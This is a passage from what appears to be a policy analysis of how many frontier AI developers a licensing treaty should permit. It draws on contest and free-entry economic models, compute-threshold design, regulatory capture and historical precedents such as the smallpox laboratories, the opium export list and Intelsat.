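Suppose N equal entrants compete for a prize P. Each pays a fixed cost F to enter and c for each unit of research, and its chance of winning is its share of all the research done. Each entrant then does (N − 1)/N² × P/c units. The factor (N − 1)/N², which also governs racing in Polborn's model, is highest when N is 2. Total research is (1 − 1/N) × P/c, which keeps rising as more entrants join.

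For a given prize, then, more entrants produce more research. But the sponsor can also charge for entry. Each entrant expects a profit of P/N² − F, so it will pay up to that amount to take part. To get a total of Z units of research, the sponsor has to offer a prize of cZN/(N − 1). After it has collected the entry fees, its net cost is

cZ + N × F

The first part pays for the research and does not depend on N, the number of entrants. The second pays each entrant's fixed cost, F, so a third entrant raises the total cost by F without adding to the research. A single entrant would cost even less, but without a competitor it would have no reason to do any work.

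If the entrants are unequal, a third is normally less efficient than the first two, which strengthens the case for two. Fullerton and McAfee prove the result assuming that the weakest entrant's research cost, relative to the group's average, does not fall as the group grows. Because the sponsor depends on the two entrants, it should take care to choose the best ones.

Unlike such a contest, a licensing regime does not buy a fixed amount of research. Customers pay the licensees, who might pay nothing to the regime. The model also assumes that a unit of research is equally useful whoever does it, so it leaves out the benefit of a third entrant trying something the others had not thought of.

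### Uncertain directions reward more attempts

That omission matters most when nobody knows which approach will work. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined 9,661 software contests and found that adding competitors made everybody work less but made an exceptional solution more likely. The loss of effort mattered more for problems with a fairly predictable solution, while the extra attempts mattered more for highly uncertain ones. Uncertainty also made competitors less discouraged by additional rivals.

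The table shows both parts of the argument. The second column gives total research in the contest model, as a percentage of P/c. The third gives how far the best attempt is expected to exceed the average, in standard deviations, if each licensee makes one attempt and the results are independent and normally distributed.

| Licensees | Total research for a given prize | Expected lead of the best attempt over the average |
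|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.16 |
| 6 | 83% | 1.27 |

The benefit of each extra attempt also shrinks, though less abruptly than the price cuts in the earlier table. The fifth licensee adds about a quarter as much as the second. The value of this gain depends on the size of a standard deviation, which is large in a field where one approach might succeed spectacularly and the rest fail. If half the variation came from methods all licensees shared, every figure in the third column would fall by about 30 percent. A licensee can also make several attempts itself, but it may drop one that threatens the product it already sells.

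*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrected an earlier theory that every contestant tries less hard as more enter. The most expert may work harder, because a larger field is likely to contain somebody good enough to beat them. Lakhani, Boudreau and Menietti observed this pattern in practice in *Performance Responses To Competition Across Skill-Levels In Rank Order Tournaments*, where most contestants did worse with more rivals but the most skilled did better. A sixth licence might therefore spur the leading developer and discourage those in the middle.

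Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), proposed a similar explanation for whole industries. They found that innovation first rose with competition and then fell. Firms level with their rivals innovate to get ahead because competition would otherwise take away their profits. A firm that is far behind gains little by catching up if it will then face fierce competition, so that prospect discourages it from innovating.

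The inverted U does not give a value for N, because the study measured competition by profitability, not by the number of firms. It suggests that the same number of licensees could have opposite effects on innovation in different years. Among developers as evenly matched as the three leaders that Cotra described, more competition should produce more innovation. If one of them pulled well ahead, the others might stop trying because of lower margins.

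Inventors also need to profit from what they discover. Genakos and colleagues cite the economist Richard Gilbert, who surveyed the research and concluded that competition broadly strengthens the incentive to innovate if inventors have exclusive rights, and weakens it if they do not. AI developers keep many of their methods secret, but rivals hire their staff and study their products. The faster discoveries leak, the less a large number of licensees would encourage invention.

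### The cost of repeating a training run

In the contest model, each additional entrant adds a fixed cost, F. For a frontier developer, much of F is the training run. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates that one frontier run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, based on a scenario model rather than developers' accounts. If each licensee did one run, five licensees would spend $7.5 billion, compared with $3 billion for two. The extra $4.5 billion is small beside the $125 to $145 billion that Meta alone planned to invest in 2026.

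The cost of additional licensees may not stay small. Matsuoka assumes that the computing used in a frontier run grows 2.5-fold a year. Hardware becomes only 10 to 25 percent cheaper per operation each year, because memory is scarce and makes up 40 to 50 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components. A frontier run would then cost $18 billion in 2030 if memory prices return to normal from 2028, and $38 billion if the shortage continues. Three additional licensees, each doing one run, would add $54 billion to $114 billion.

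Licensees have to recover that money from their margins. At the margins in the first table, each licensee would need $6 billion in sales to pay for a $1.5 billion training run if there were two licensees, and $15 billion if there were five. For an $18 billion run, each would need $72 billion or $180 billion. As training becomes more expensive, customers may therefore be able to support fewer licensees, whatever number a treaty permits.

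When chips are scarce, dividing them among more licensees also delays the best model. If the supply is fixed and goes entirely to training, each of two licensees gets half and each of five gets a fifth, which is 2.5 times less. At the growth rate that Matsuoka assumes, that difference equals exactly one year of growth, so the best model would arrive about a year later with five licensees than with two, unless one of the five found a much better method. In practice the gap would be smaller, because developers also use chips to run experiments and serve customers, and serving customers takes about the same number of chips however many companies own them.

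Some of the work that competing licensees repeat is useful. Training runs with different data or methods are separate attempts at an uncertain problem, and a second model gives inspectors and customers something to compare with the first. Repeating a run with the same data and methods is mostly waste. Licensees could avoid some of this waste by sharing routine components such as data-cleaning tools, though competition authorities would need to approve the joint work.

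### How hard newcomers can compete

A licence does not make a newcomer a strong competitor. Running a trained model depends heavily on how quickly the chips can move data in and out of memory, so Matsuoka compares costs per petabyte moved. A company that bought new chips in 2026 would pay about $0.174, including the purchase price. An established company that had already recovered the cost of its older chips would pay about $0.054, less than a third as much. For chips bought in 2027, the newcomer would pay about twice as much as the established company. By 2030 it would pay three to four times as much, as established companies finish paying for newer machines.

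An established licensee can thus set a price that is profitable for itself but would ruin a newcomer, and hold it there for the life of the newcomer's chips. If a regime issued a sixth licence to lower prices, the new licensee might not be able to afford to undercut the others. By this reasoning, the best time to add a licensee is just after a new generation of chips has cut the cost of entry.

Newcomers and established developers can rent computing power instead. Matsuoka reports that xAI has leased its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 200,000 AI chips, to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. At that price, five weeks' rent would pay for a frontier training run. Meta is also setting up a business to rent out computing power. Such deals let a company compete without building a data centre, but they also make one frontier developer the landlord of another. A regulator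 that counts xAI and Anthropic as two independent competitors should check what would happen to Anthropic if the lease ended.

### Competition from below the frontier

Licensees would also compete with models that need no frontier licence. Many of these are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained model. According to Matsuoka, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026 under a permissive licence, matched or beat the leading proprietary models of the time on long coding and agent tasks, at about a sixth of the price. Some customers already use software that sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it.

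Such models are also much cheaper to develop. Matsuoka estimates that reproducing the previous frontier costs about a fortieth as much as a new frontier run today, and will cost around $5 million by 2030. Developers start from a published model, then train it further by trial and error and on the outputs of stronger models. A cap on frontier licences would not end this competition unless the regime set its threshold as low as Scher and colleagues propose.

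Open models limit what a small group of licensees could charge, because a customer whose work an open model does well enough will not pay much more for a frontier model. Licensees would have the most power over prices with customers who need the most capable models, for example for difficult research or long tasks where a mistake is expensive. Matsuoka suggests that only 10 to 20 percent of AI output will command premium prices. If the premium price were seven times the ordinary one, that output would account for between 44 and 64 percent of spending. A cap on licensees could therefore leave most uses of AI competitive and still affect about half of what customers spend.

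Open models also improve access, since no licensee can withdraw a model that somebody has already downloaded. A government that the licensees refused to serve could run one on a national supercomputer without having to recover the cost. Private users may find running one more expensive than they expect. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words) on identical hardware ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how busy the machines were. A small hospital might leave its own chips idle most of the night, while a company with thousands of customers would not.

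How well this competition survives depends on the regime's other rules. Open models improve partly because their developers learn from frontier models. If licensees had to keep their best models from the public, or a treaty forbade them to publish any model in full, developers below the frontier would have less to build on. Limiting how fast licensees could advance would have the opposite effect, because it would give everyone else time to catch up. Customers would then have more choice, but regulators would have to decide whether to start requiring a licence for an open model that had nearly reached the frontier.

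### When faster invention is the worry

Counting invention as a benefit assumes that people want it sooner. A sponsor who wanted a new medicine would welcome the rise in total research from 50 to 80 percent in the contest table. Regulators worried that frontier AI will arrive before anyone can control it would see the same rise as racing. Dividing a fixed stock of chips among five licensees instead of two causes a one-year delay, which would hurt patients waiting for a treatment but also give researchers more of the time they need to make AI safe.

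If a regime set a common limit on the capability of new models, licensees could still compete to make existing ones cheaper, more reliable and easier to use in places such as hospitals and factories. Adding licensees would then still lower prices but would do much less to speed up frontier development. Mobile operators compete in a similar way when they all use the same generation of network technology.

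Some inventions both benefit customers and make more capable models possible, so the two can't be fully separated. A method that halves the cost of training lets customers pay less for the same model. It also lets a licensee build a more capable model with the same chips, and lets a secret project train a model with half as many. Inspectors would probably want licensees to report such methods confidentially, and if the reports leaked, the reward for inventing the methods would shrink.

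More attempts would be most useful in safety research, because nobody knows which approach will work and a success helps everyone. The evidence from uncertain software problems suggests that many teams should try. They need access to frontier models, but they do not all need a licence to train one. A regime could require licensees to give universities and non-profit laboratories that access, which would allow more attempts without increasing the number of licensees.

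## How entry criteria produce a number without naming one

If a treaty sets no cap, as Smith proposes, the number of licensed developers depends largely on how much it costs to meet the entry criteria. Secure buildings, safety tests and insurance are expensive, and only so many developers can earn enough in the market to cover them.

### How many developers a market can support

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, analysed a market in which rivals sell the same product and each decides how much to sell. The price is a − bQ, where Q is the total amount sold, and each unit costs c to produce. With N equal firms, each sells (a − c)/(b(N + 1)) units at a price that exceeds c by (a − c)/(N + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before fixed costs:

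S/(N + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b

S measures the size of the market. Each firm also pays a fixed cost, F, to enter, which here includes the cost of meeting the licence conditions as well as the training run. Firms keep entering as long as the profit covers F, so they stop when

(N + 1)² = S/F

If S is 64 times F, seven firms enter. If stricter safety and security rules then quadruple F, S/F falls to 16 and only three firms enter, even though the rules don't specify a number of firms. If the market later grows fourfold, it can support seven firms again.

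### Seven firms where three would be best

Free entry can also bring in too many firms. Mankiw and Whinston define the best number as the one that gives the largest total surplus, which is what customers gain from buying plus what firms earn after fixed costs. In this market it solves

(N + 1)³ = S/F

When S/F is 64, the best number of firms is three, but seven enter. The seventh firm covers its fixed cost, but much of its revenue comes from customers it took from the other six. Its entry increases total output slightly and costs society another F. The table shows this example with F set to 1.

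| Firms | Profit of each before fixed costs | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 25.3 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 24.5 |

Having seven firms instead of three wastes 2.5 units, about 9 percent of the best total. With two to five firms, the loss is under one unit, so the exact number within that range matters little in the model.

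Mankiw and Whinston suggest a licensing fee as a remedy. A fee of 3 would reduce entry to three firms and raise total surplus to 27, because the regulator receives the money and can spend it on something else. Safety rules that cost each firm 3 would also leave three firms, but the firms would use up the money complying with them. Total surplus would be 18, 6.5 less than with seven firms and no rules, so the rules are worth having if their safety benefits are worth more than 6.5. But a regulator that only wants fewer licensees should charge for the licence instead of adding conditions.

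Free entry usually produces too many firms when products are identical, prices stay above production costs and newcomers take sales from existing firms. Since firms come in whole numbers, there can also be too few, but never by more than one. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extended the result to industries with limited economies of scale. Collusion makes the waste worse, because firms acting as a cartel sell the same total amount however many there are. One firm would be enough, yet others keep entering until their fixed costs have used up the profits.

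The result can reverse if products differ. A newcomer that offers something new benefits customers by more than it can charge them, so too few firms may enter. AI models are only partly interchangeable, so it is uncertain whether too many developers or too few would enter. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, one of the first attempts to measure the problem, used data from 135 American cities with different numbers of stations, but a regulator of frontier AI would have only one market to learn from.

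### What the model leaves out

Total surplus does not include the harm from a catastrophe. If each licensee adds an uncompensated expected harm to outsiders, two firms become better than three in the table once that harm exceeds about 0.6 per firm, and one becomes better than two once it exceeds 3.4. The model also omits benefits that point towards a larger N, such as a second developer's ability to expose the first one's misconduct or to carry on if the first one fails.

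It also assumes that every entrant must make a profit. A government that wants its own frontier developer can pay F from taxes. In the example where F is 4, three state-funded licensees would leave no room for a commercial one, but a fourth government could still fund another. Strict criteria might then change who holds the licences more than how many there are.

Universities and the non-profit laboratories that Bengio proposed may have no sales revenue to cover the cost of compliance, so an expensive condition is likely to exclude them first, even if they are more careful than the companies that can afford it. To include them, a regime would have to pay for their security or lend them a secure data centre.

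### Conditions that work as a cap

Security requirements could easily bring N to zero. In 2024, a regime that required the third of RAND's five security levels would have licensed nobody, while one that accepted the second might have licensed every leading company that had reached it. Belfield would introduce national rules in phases, starting with risk assessments before frontier training runs, then better security, then usage reports and data centre audits. This gives developers time to comply, but N may fall at each phase. Companies would probably need the host government's help to meet a standard high enough to stop foreign intelligence services, and the government could choose which companies to help.

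If insurance is compulsory, the number of licensees depends partly on how much risk insurers will accept. Insurers have good reason to limit their total exposure if one flaw could produce claims against every licensee at once. As a hypothetical example, if they were willing to cover $20 billion of AI liability in total, and each licensee had to hold $5 billion of cover, there could be at most four licensees.

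A requirement to prove that a system is safe could set almost any standard. Lorica (2026), who is generally wary of new AI rules, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had met them. If developers must prove that a very advanced system will never escape control, Scher and colleagues' argument applies and N is zero. If they only have to file a report, N is the number of developers able to write one.

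Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early case for licensing the release of frontier models and perhaps their development. They suggest that future standards might require state-of-the-art methods for making AI behave as intended. If the best method is one company's secret, a strict reading of this apparently neutral requirement would leave that company as the only licensee. A regime with such a rule should probably require the owner to share the method.

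Discretion is the hardest of these limits to see. American state laws leave little room for it because regulators cannot refuse permission. Just Security notes that California and New York require frontier developers to disclose what their models can do but give regulators no power to halt a release. Illinois has since passed its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

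The federal government has gone further without a licensing law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order for voluntary testing of new models. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Anthropic withdrew the models everywhere because it could not tell which users were American. OpenAI then limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch.

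The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, under a framework that the administration finalised in August and would not publish. Rinehart (2026) called it an "ad hoc licensing regime" in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*.

These decisions concerned the release of models, not their training, but they can still affect the number of developers. A developer that cannot sell a model does not recover its fixed cost. If reviews take up half the time every licensee's models could be earning money, S halves, and the number of firms in the example falls from seven to four. If the rules are unpublished, a developer cannot estimate that delay before it spends the money.

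### How a threshold ages

A regime must also define who needs a licence. Most proposals set a threshold for the amount of computing in a training run, so a developer that cannot meet the criteria for a licence may use no more than that amount. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford a run above a fixed threshold, and more need a licence. If computing gets 10 to 25 percent cheaper each year, as Matsuoka assumes, a $100 million run will cost between $24 million and $59 million after five years. Senate Bill 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Critics objected that this threshold would reach far beyond the frontier as computing got cheaper, and legislators added a second condition, that the computing cost at least $100 million.

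Better algorithms, by contrast, let developers do more without crossing the threshold. At the low end of the estimates that Barnett cites, the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching the ability of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁴ in a little over four years. If the threshold were still 10²⁶, anyone could then train such a model without a licence.

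Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, point to image recognition, where the cost of training a system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. They argue that licensing can delay the spread of any given ability by a few years at most, because eventually too many organisations will be able to afford it for anyone to police them.

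Whether N rises or falls over time depends on how the regime defines the frontier. Toner and Fist, reporting on a series of expert workshops, distinguish models at or beyond the current cutting edge from models above a fixed level of risk. Under a fixed definition, training a qualifying model keeps getting cheaper. If F consists entirely of training costs and falls to a quarter of its original value, the seven firms in the example become fifteen. Under a moving definition, developers have to keep up with the leaders, and Matsuoka expects the cost of a frontier run to rise at least twelvefold by 2030. That increase would reduce the seven firms to one unless the market also grew.

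Safety rules slow the rise in the number of firms because the cost of compliance need not fall with the price of chips. Suppose training costs 1 and compliance costs 3, so that the total cost F is 4 and three firms enter. If training becomes four times cheaper, F falls only to 3.25, and there is still room for only three firms. But organisations that can afford to train such a model but not to comply may train it in secret or move to a country outside the regime.

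*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) recommends that regulators update the threshold. To do so, they need to know how efficient the best algorithms are, which developers would rather keep secret. The paper suggests that regulators estimate efficiency from each model's computing use and test scores, without seeing the algorithms. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would also mean that organisations needed a licence for work they could do without one the year before.

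There are also disputes about how to measure computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether to count computing used to generate training data, repeat a failed run, or let a model keep learning after release. Each answer could move some developers across the threshold. They also cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Toner and Fist expect developers to look for accounting tricks, much as bank customers split up transactions to stay below American banks' $10,000 reporting threshold.

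Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers. A spending test spares small companies and is easier for legislators to follow, but it misses a developer that reaches the frontier while spending less. Matsuoka estimates that a single frontier training run already costs $1.5 billion, so within a few years a $1 billion threshold may no longer distinguish the leaders from companies well behind them.

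### Certifying countries instead of developers

Trager and colleagues propose an international regime with no cap. A new International AI Organization would certify states, and each certified state would license its own developers. To qualify, a state might have to require three kinds of licence:

- for developing and releasing any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for instance 10²⁴ operations;
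- for companies that train such models, which would have to show good security and a record of compliance;
- for data centres above a set size, for instance 1,000 specialised chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers or projects.

States would enforce the regime through trade. Certified states would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell them chips. The organisation could make these trade bans a condition of certification, so enforcement would be automatic unless a government changed its own law. The model is aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. After Kyrgyzstan did poorly in a 2016 audit, specialists from four countries went there to help it meet the standard. Similar help with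 AI could enable more states to license a developer, and small states could ask the organisation to monitor their companies for them.

One reason to certify states is that the United States would not want international inspectors to learn how its best developers train their models. Under this plan, American regulators would do most of the inspecting, but other governments would have to trust them. Each government has a reason to read the criteria generously for its own companies, so several countries could add to N without openly breaking the rules. The organisation would judge whether a state's regulators were effective as well as whether the right laws existed, but it might not detect a slightly lenient decision about one developer.

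Withdrawing a state's certificate is also a blunt penalty, because it punishes every licensee in that state, including the careful ones. If most frontier developers were American, other countries would hesitate to cut themselves off from nearly all of them because of one company's breach. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a frontier project under direct military authority would not count towards N.

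Later proposals give international bodies more to do. Belfield combines national rules based on computing power with an international agency that would eventually inspect data centres and an agreement to control the best chips. His plan relies less on trust between regulators, but it also sets no cap on the number of developers. A smaller club of allied states could start sooner, as Trager and colleagues point out, but outsiders would have less reason to accept its rules as legitimate.

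States have begun to build some of the international arrangements that certification would need. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries on whether they recognise one another's AI certificates, cooperate in investigations, and have taken decisions against foreign AI providers. None of these measures depends on the number of developers, so a country could do well on all of them whether it licensed one company or thirty.

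### Who gains from strict criteria

Companies that already meet the criteria may want them to be strict. Kapoor and Narayanan call the industry's lobbying for licences regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. They add that licensed companies could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. In 2026, critics with different politics raised the objection. Noah, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz among critics who warned that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the profits of existing firms. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major long-distance carrier.

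People from industry have been closely involved in the drafting. Anderljung's co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, two of Trager's co-authors worked at Microsoft, and Toner and Fist's workshops had technical contributors from Microsoft and OpenAI. These ties are a reason to ask who could meet each condition on the day it took effect. They don't make the arguments wrong, and few people outside the companies knew enough to write detailed rules.

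In the entry model, incumbents gain most from rules that cost newcomers more than they cost incumbents, such as a requirement for a long safety record or an exemption for existing data centres. If a rule raises F from 1 to 4 for everyone, three firms survive, but each earns 4 and pays 4, so they make no profit. If newcomers pay 4 and three incumbents still pay 1, no newcomer enters and each incumbent keeps a profit of 3. A regulator could look for this difference in cost when companies ask for stricter rules.

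A fixed cap would not remove the incentive to lobby. With F at 1 and a cap of three, each licence is again worth 3, and applicants could rationally spend up to that amount to win one. Mankiw and Whinston cite Richard Posner's 1975 argument that competition for monopoly positions turns the monopoly's profits into waste. Companies without a licence would lobby to raise the cap, while licence holders would lobby to keep it. Since governments would negotiate the places, companies would recruit them as allies. A fee of 3 would remove most of what companies stand to gain under either system, although they would then lobby over the fee.

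### A fixed number or open criteria

With a cap, governments know how many licensees to expect, so they can plan inspections and bargain over national shares. Developers have less certainty, because one may spend billions preparing for a licence and then find every place taken. With published criteria, a developer can work out what it has to do, but governments can only guess how many will succeed. Their guess could be badly wrong if a new training method or an insurer's change of mind altered the cost of entry.

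Criteria also make it easier to treat applicants fairly. *Leviathan Waking* describes how the US Food and Drug Administration must justify refusing a medicine. The law lists the permitted reasons, the agency explains its decision in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to a court. An AI regulator could follow the same process when refusing a developer that failed a security test. Under a cap, it would also need a way to choose among developers that had met every criterion, such as a ranking, an auction or a diplomatic bargain. Trade agreements may restrict such a cap. But criteria lose their advantage in fairness if officials can apply them as they like. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve one from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

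The same essay in Hyperdimensional draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield to argue that voters and their representatives should decide how much catastrophic risk to accept and what to trade for safety, while specialists should decide how to carry out those choices. By that reasoning, specialists should judge whether a developer meets the entry criteria, but voters and their representatives should decide how much concentration of power to tolerate. A regime that controls the number of developers only through security levels and insurance terms leaves much of that decision to engineers and underwriters.

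Open criteria make it easier for a newcomer with a safer or cheaper method to enter, since it can apply as soon as it qualifies. If there were a cap and it was full, the newcomer would have to wait for a licensee to leave, buy an existing one, or move to a country outside the treaty. Open criteria work less well when many developers qualify. If twenty qualified and the inspectors could watch only eight, the regulator would be tempted to fail some of them on conditions it did not believe in. The treaty could instead set a number of licensees above which the parties must review each new applicant. If that number were six, the parties would have a fixed time to admit a seventh qualified applicant, raise the fee or refuse the applicant, and would have to publish their reasons.

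## Treaties that fixed who could hold a licence, and what became of the number

Governments have chosen between a fixed number and open criteria before. Some treaties named the holders of a dangerous or scarce thing, others allowed each state the same small number, and a few set criteria for who qualified. None of these cases is very close to frontier AI, but they show which limits lasted and who could change them.

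### Two laboratories for smallpox

Only two laboratories may keep variola, the virus that causes smallpox. One belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other is a Russian state virology centre in Koltsovo, Siberia. In the mid-1970s nobody knew how many laboratories held the virus, so the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote to governments and to 823 virus laboratories, and searched medical journals for anyone who had published work on it. By late 1978 it had found 76 laboratories with stocks, 65 of which had already destroyed them or handed them over, according to Hammond (2011) in *Smallpox stocks do not belong to the United States or Russia*.

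Accidents helped reduce the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus. In 1973 a worker at a London laboratory caught smallpox, and two hospital visitors died of it. In 1977 a WHO workshop concluded that "risk is directly related to the number of laboratories", and wanted that number reviewed periodically. In 1978, after the disease had disappeared from nature, a photographer working above a laboratory in Birmingham caught it and died.

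The commission that certified the end of smallpox would have allowed up to four laboratories to keep the virus. Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011) reports that four countries still declared stocks in 1981, but Britain sent its collection to the United States in 1982 and South Africa destroyed its own in 1983. That left two laboratories, one in each superpower, though nobody had calculated that two was the right number. Hammond notes that observers often assume Cold War politics influenced the choice, and it is hard to imagine either side accepting a single laboratory in the other's territory.

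The official number has held for more than forty years. WHO inspects both laboratories every two years, and inspectors who visited Atlanta in April and May 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction. But WHO's original survey was voluntary, so it could not rule out hidden stocks. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that 16 old vials were found in an American facility in 2014, and that six of them contained live virus. More seriously, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the biological weapons programme in the Soviet Union, one of the two hosts, later said that the programme had produced smallpox virus by the ton in the 1980s. Inspectors visiting the authorised laboratory would probably not have discovered this, because the production was elsewhere.

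Many governments resent the arrangement, which was supposed to be temporary. In 1986 a WHO committee recommended that both laboratories destroy their stocks the following year. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention" of the stocks. In 2011 the United States and Russia asked to wait five years before even discussing a date for destruction, while many other countries wanted it as soon as possible. After two days of argument, the countries put the decision off for three years, Medical Xpress (2011) reported. In 2024, according to WHO, member states noted that the research had also helped in emergencies caused by mpox, a related disease.

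Hammond objects to the phrase "US smallpox stocks", because many countries contributed the virus and the two laboratories hold it only with the Assembly's permission. The Assembly could withdraw that permission at any time, but could not easily enforce the decision, because the virus is in freezers guarded by the two governments that want to keep it. An international body that revoked the licence of an American or Chinese AI developer would face the same difficulty.

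Technology has also made the limit less effective, because laboratories can now assemble the virus from published information using common procedures. WHO has responded by forbidding anyone except the two authorised centres to hold more than 20 percent of the virus's DNA, which is much harder to check than a list of storage sites.

### Seven exporters of opium

The 1953 Opium Protocol allowed only seven countries to export opium: Bulgaria, Greece, India, Iran, Turkey, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. According to the conference resolutions in UNODC's *United Nations Opium Conference* (1953), negotiators wanted to limit world production to medical and scientific needs, thought that this required fewer exporting countries, and chose the ones that had exported in 1950. A listed country that gave up exporting could not return to the list, so the number could fall, but it could rise only if the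 parties amended the Protocol.

The negotiators foresaw that seven protected sellers might act as a cartel. They urged governments to prevent price-fixing and market division, and declared that the list set no precedent for limiting other kinds of trade.

The Protocol could not take effect until at least three of the seven had ratified it. United Nations records show that India did so in 1954 and Iran at the end of 1959, but Greece did not follow until February 1963. The Protocol entered into force the next month, and 21 months later the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 replaced it. A place on the list evidently did not attract most of the seven. It came with limits on their stocks and a supervisory board that could impose an embargo on a country that broke the rules.

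A draft of the Single Convention also would have limited exports to seven named countries. Boister's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* explains that opponents defeated the list by appealing to the sovereign equality of states. The Soviet bloc opposed closed lists of producers, although the Soviet Union and Bulgaria had places on the 1953 list. Both apparently cared more about the principle than about keeping out competitors.

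The compromise was Article 24 of the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*, which let countries that had exported opium in the previous ten years continue. A newcomer that wants to export up to five tons a year must notify the supervisory board, and one that wants to export more must notify the UN's Economic and Social Council. These bodies can recommend against production but cannot forbid it. A newcomer that exports more than five tons a year without the Council's approval would still have few legal customers, because the other parties may not buy from it. A smaller exporter can sell legally once it has notified the board, even if the board advises against it.

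An AI treaty could use this method. Its members might be unable to stop an outside government from training a frontier model, but they could refuse to sell chips to a developer they had not approved or to buy its services. They could also admit small entrants on easier terms, though this would be more dangerous with AI than with opium because a developer with few customers can still cause a catastrophe.

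Today India is practically the only legal exporter of opium, although the Convention allows others. Drug companies get much of their morphine from dried poppy plants, known as poppy straw, which the Convention controls less strictly. Australia, France and Spain became large producers of straw without needing approval to export opium. The industry moved to a way of making the drug that the limit did not cover, and the same could happen with a cap on developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing.

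### Intelsat's single system

In 1964 the members of Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill takes as a model for an AGI project, committed to a single global system, and its interim rules disallowed regional ones. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American reasons for wanting a single system. The United States was behind in the space race and wanted a quick success. It also wanted to bring satellites to developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology.

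The United States got 60.1 percent of the votes under these interim agreements. In return, it promised to negotiate permanent ones, and talks began in 1969. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent. They still referred to a single global system, but they created a procedure for setting up separate ones. A member that planned a rival international system had to consult Intelsat about whether the system would cause significant economic harm, but Intelsat could only make a recommendation.

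Intelsat kept its near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. Countries launched domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic. Competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination extended those cuts to poor countries. Rich countries then had less reason to support it, and its members privatised it in 2001.

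By most standards Intelsat's monopoly was a success, because it had covered every inhabited continent by 1969 and nobody was harmed when competitors appeared. An AI monopoly that lasted only ten years would be a success only if the dangerous period was over by then. Intelsat also had the advantage that other countries could not yet launch their own satellites. China can already train models not far behind the frontier, so it has less reason to accept a single project on American terms. Even in the 1960s, the armed forces built their own satellite systems outside Intelsat.

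### The same number for each state

A treaty can avoid naming favoured countries by giving every party the same allowance. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each could defend its capital and one field of missile silos against incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The limits were meant to keep both countries vulnerable, so that neither could strike first and expect to survive the reply. They settled on two areas because the Soviet Union was already defending Moscow and the United States was building a defence for its silos, and allowing each country both kinds of defence gave them equal rights.

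Two years later the United States and the Soviet Union cut the number of missile defence sites each could have from two to one. This was easy because neither had built a second site or much wanted one. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept the one protecting its missile silos in North Dakota, which it shut down in 1976 after only a few months of operation. Each side could also move its defence once, from its capital to a silo field or the reverse.

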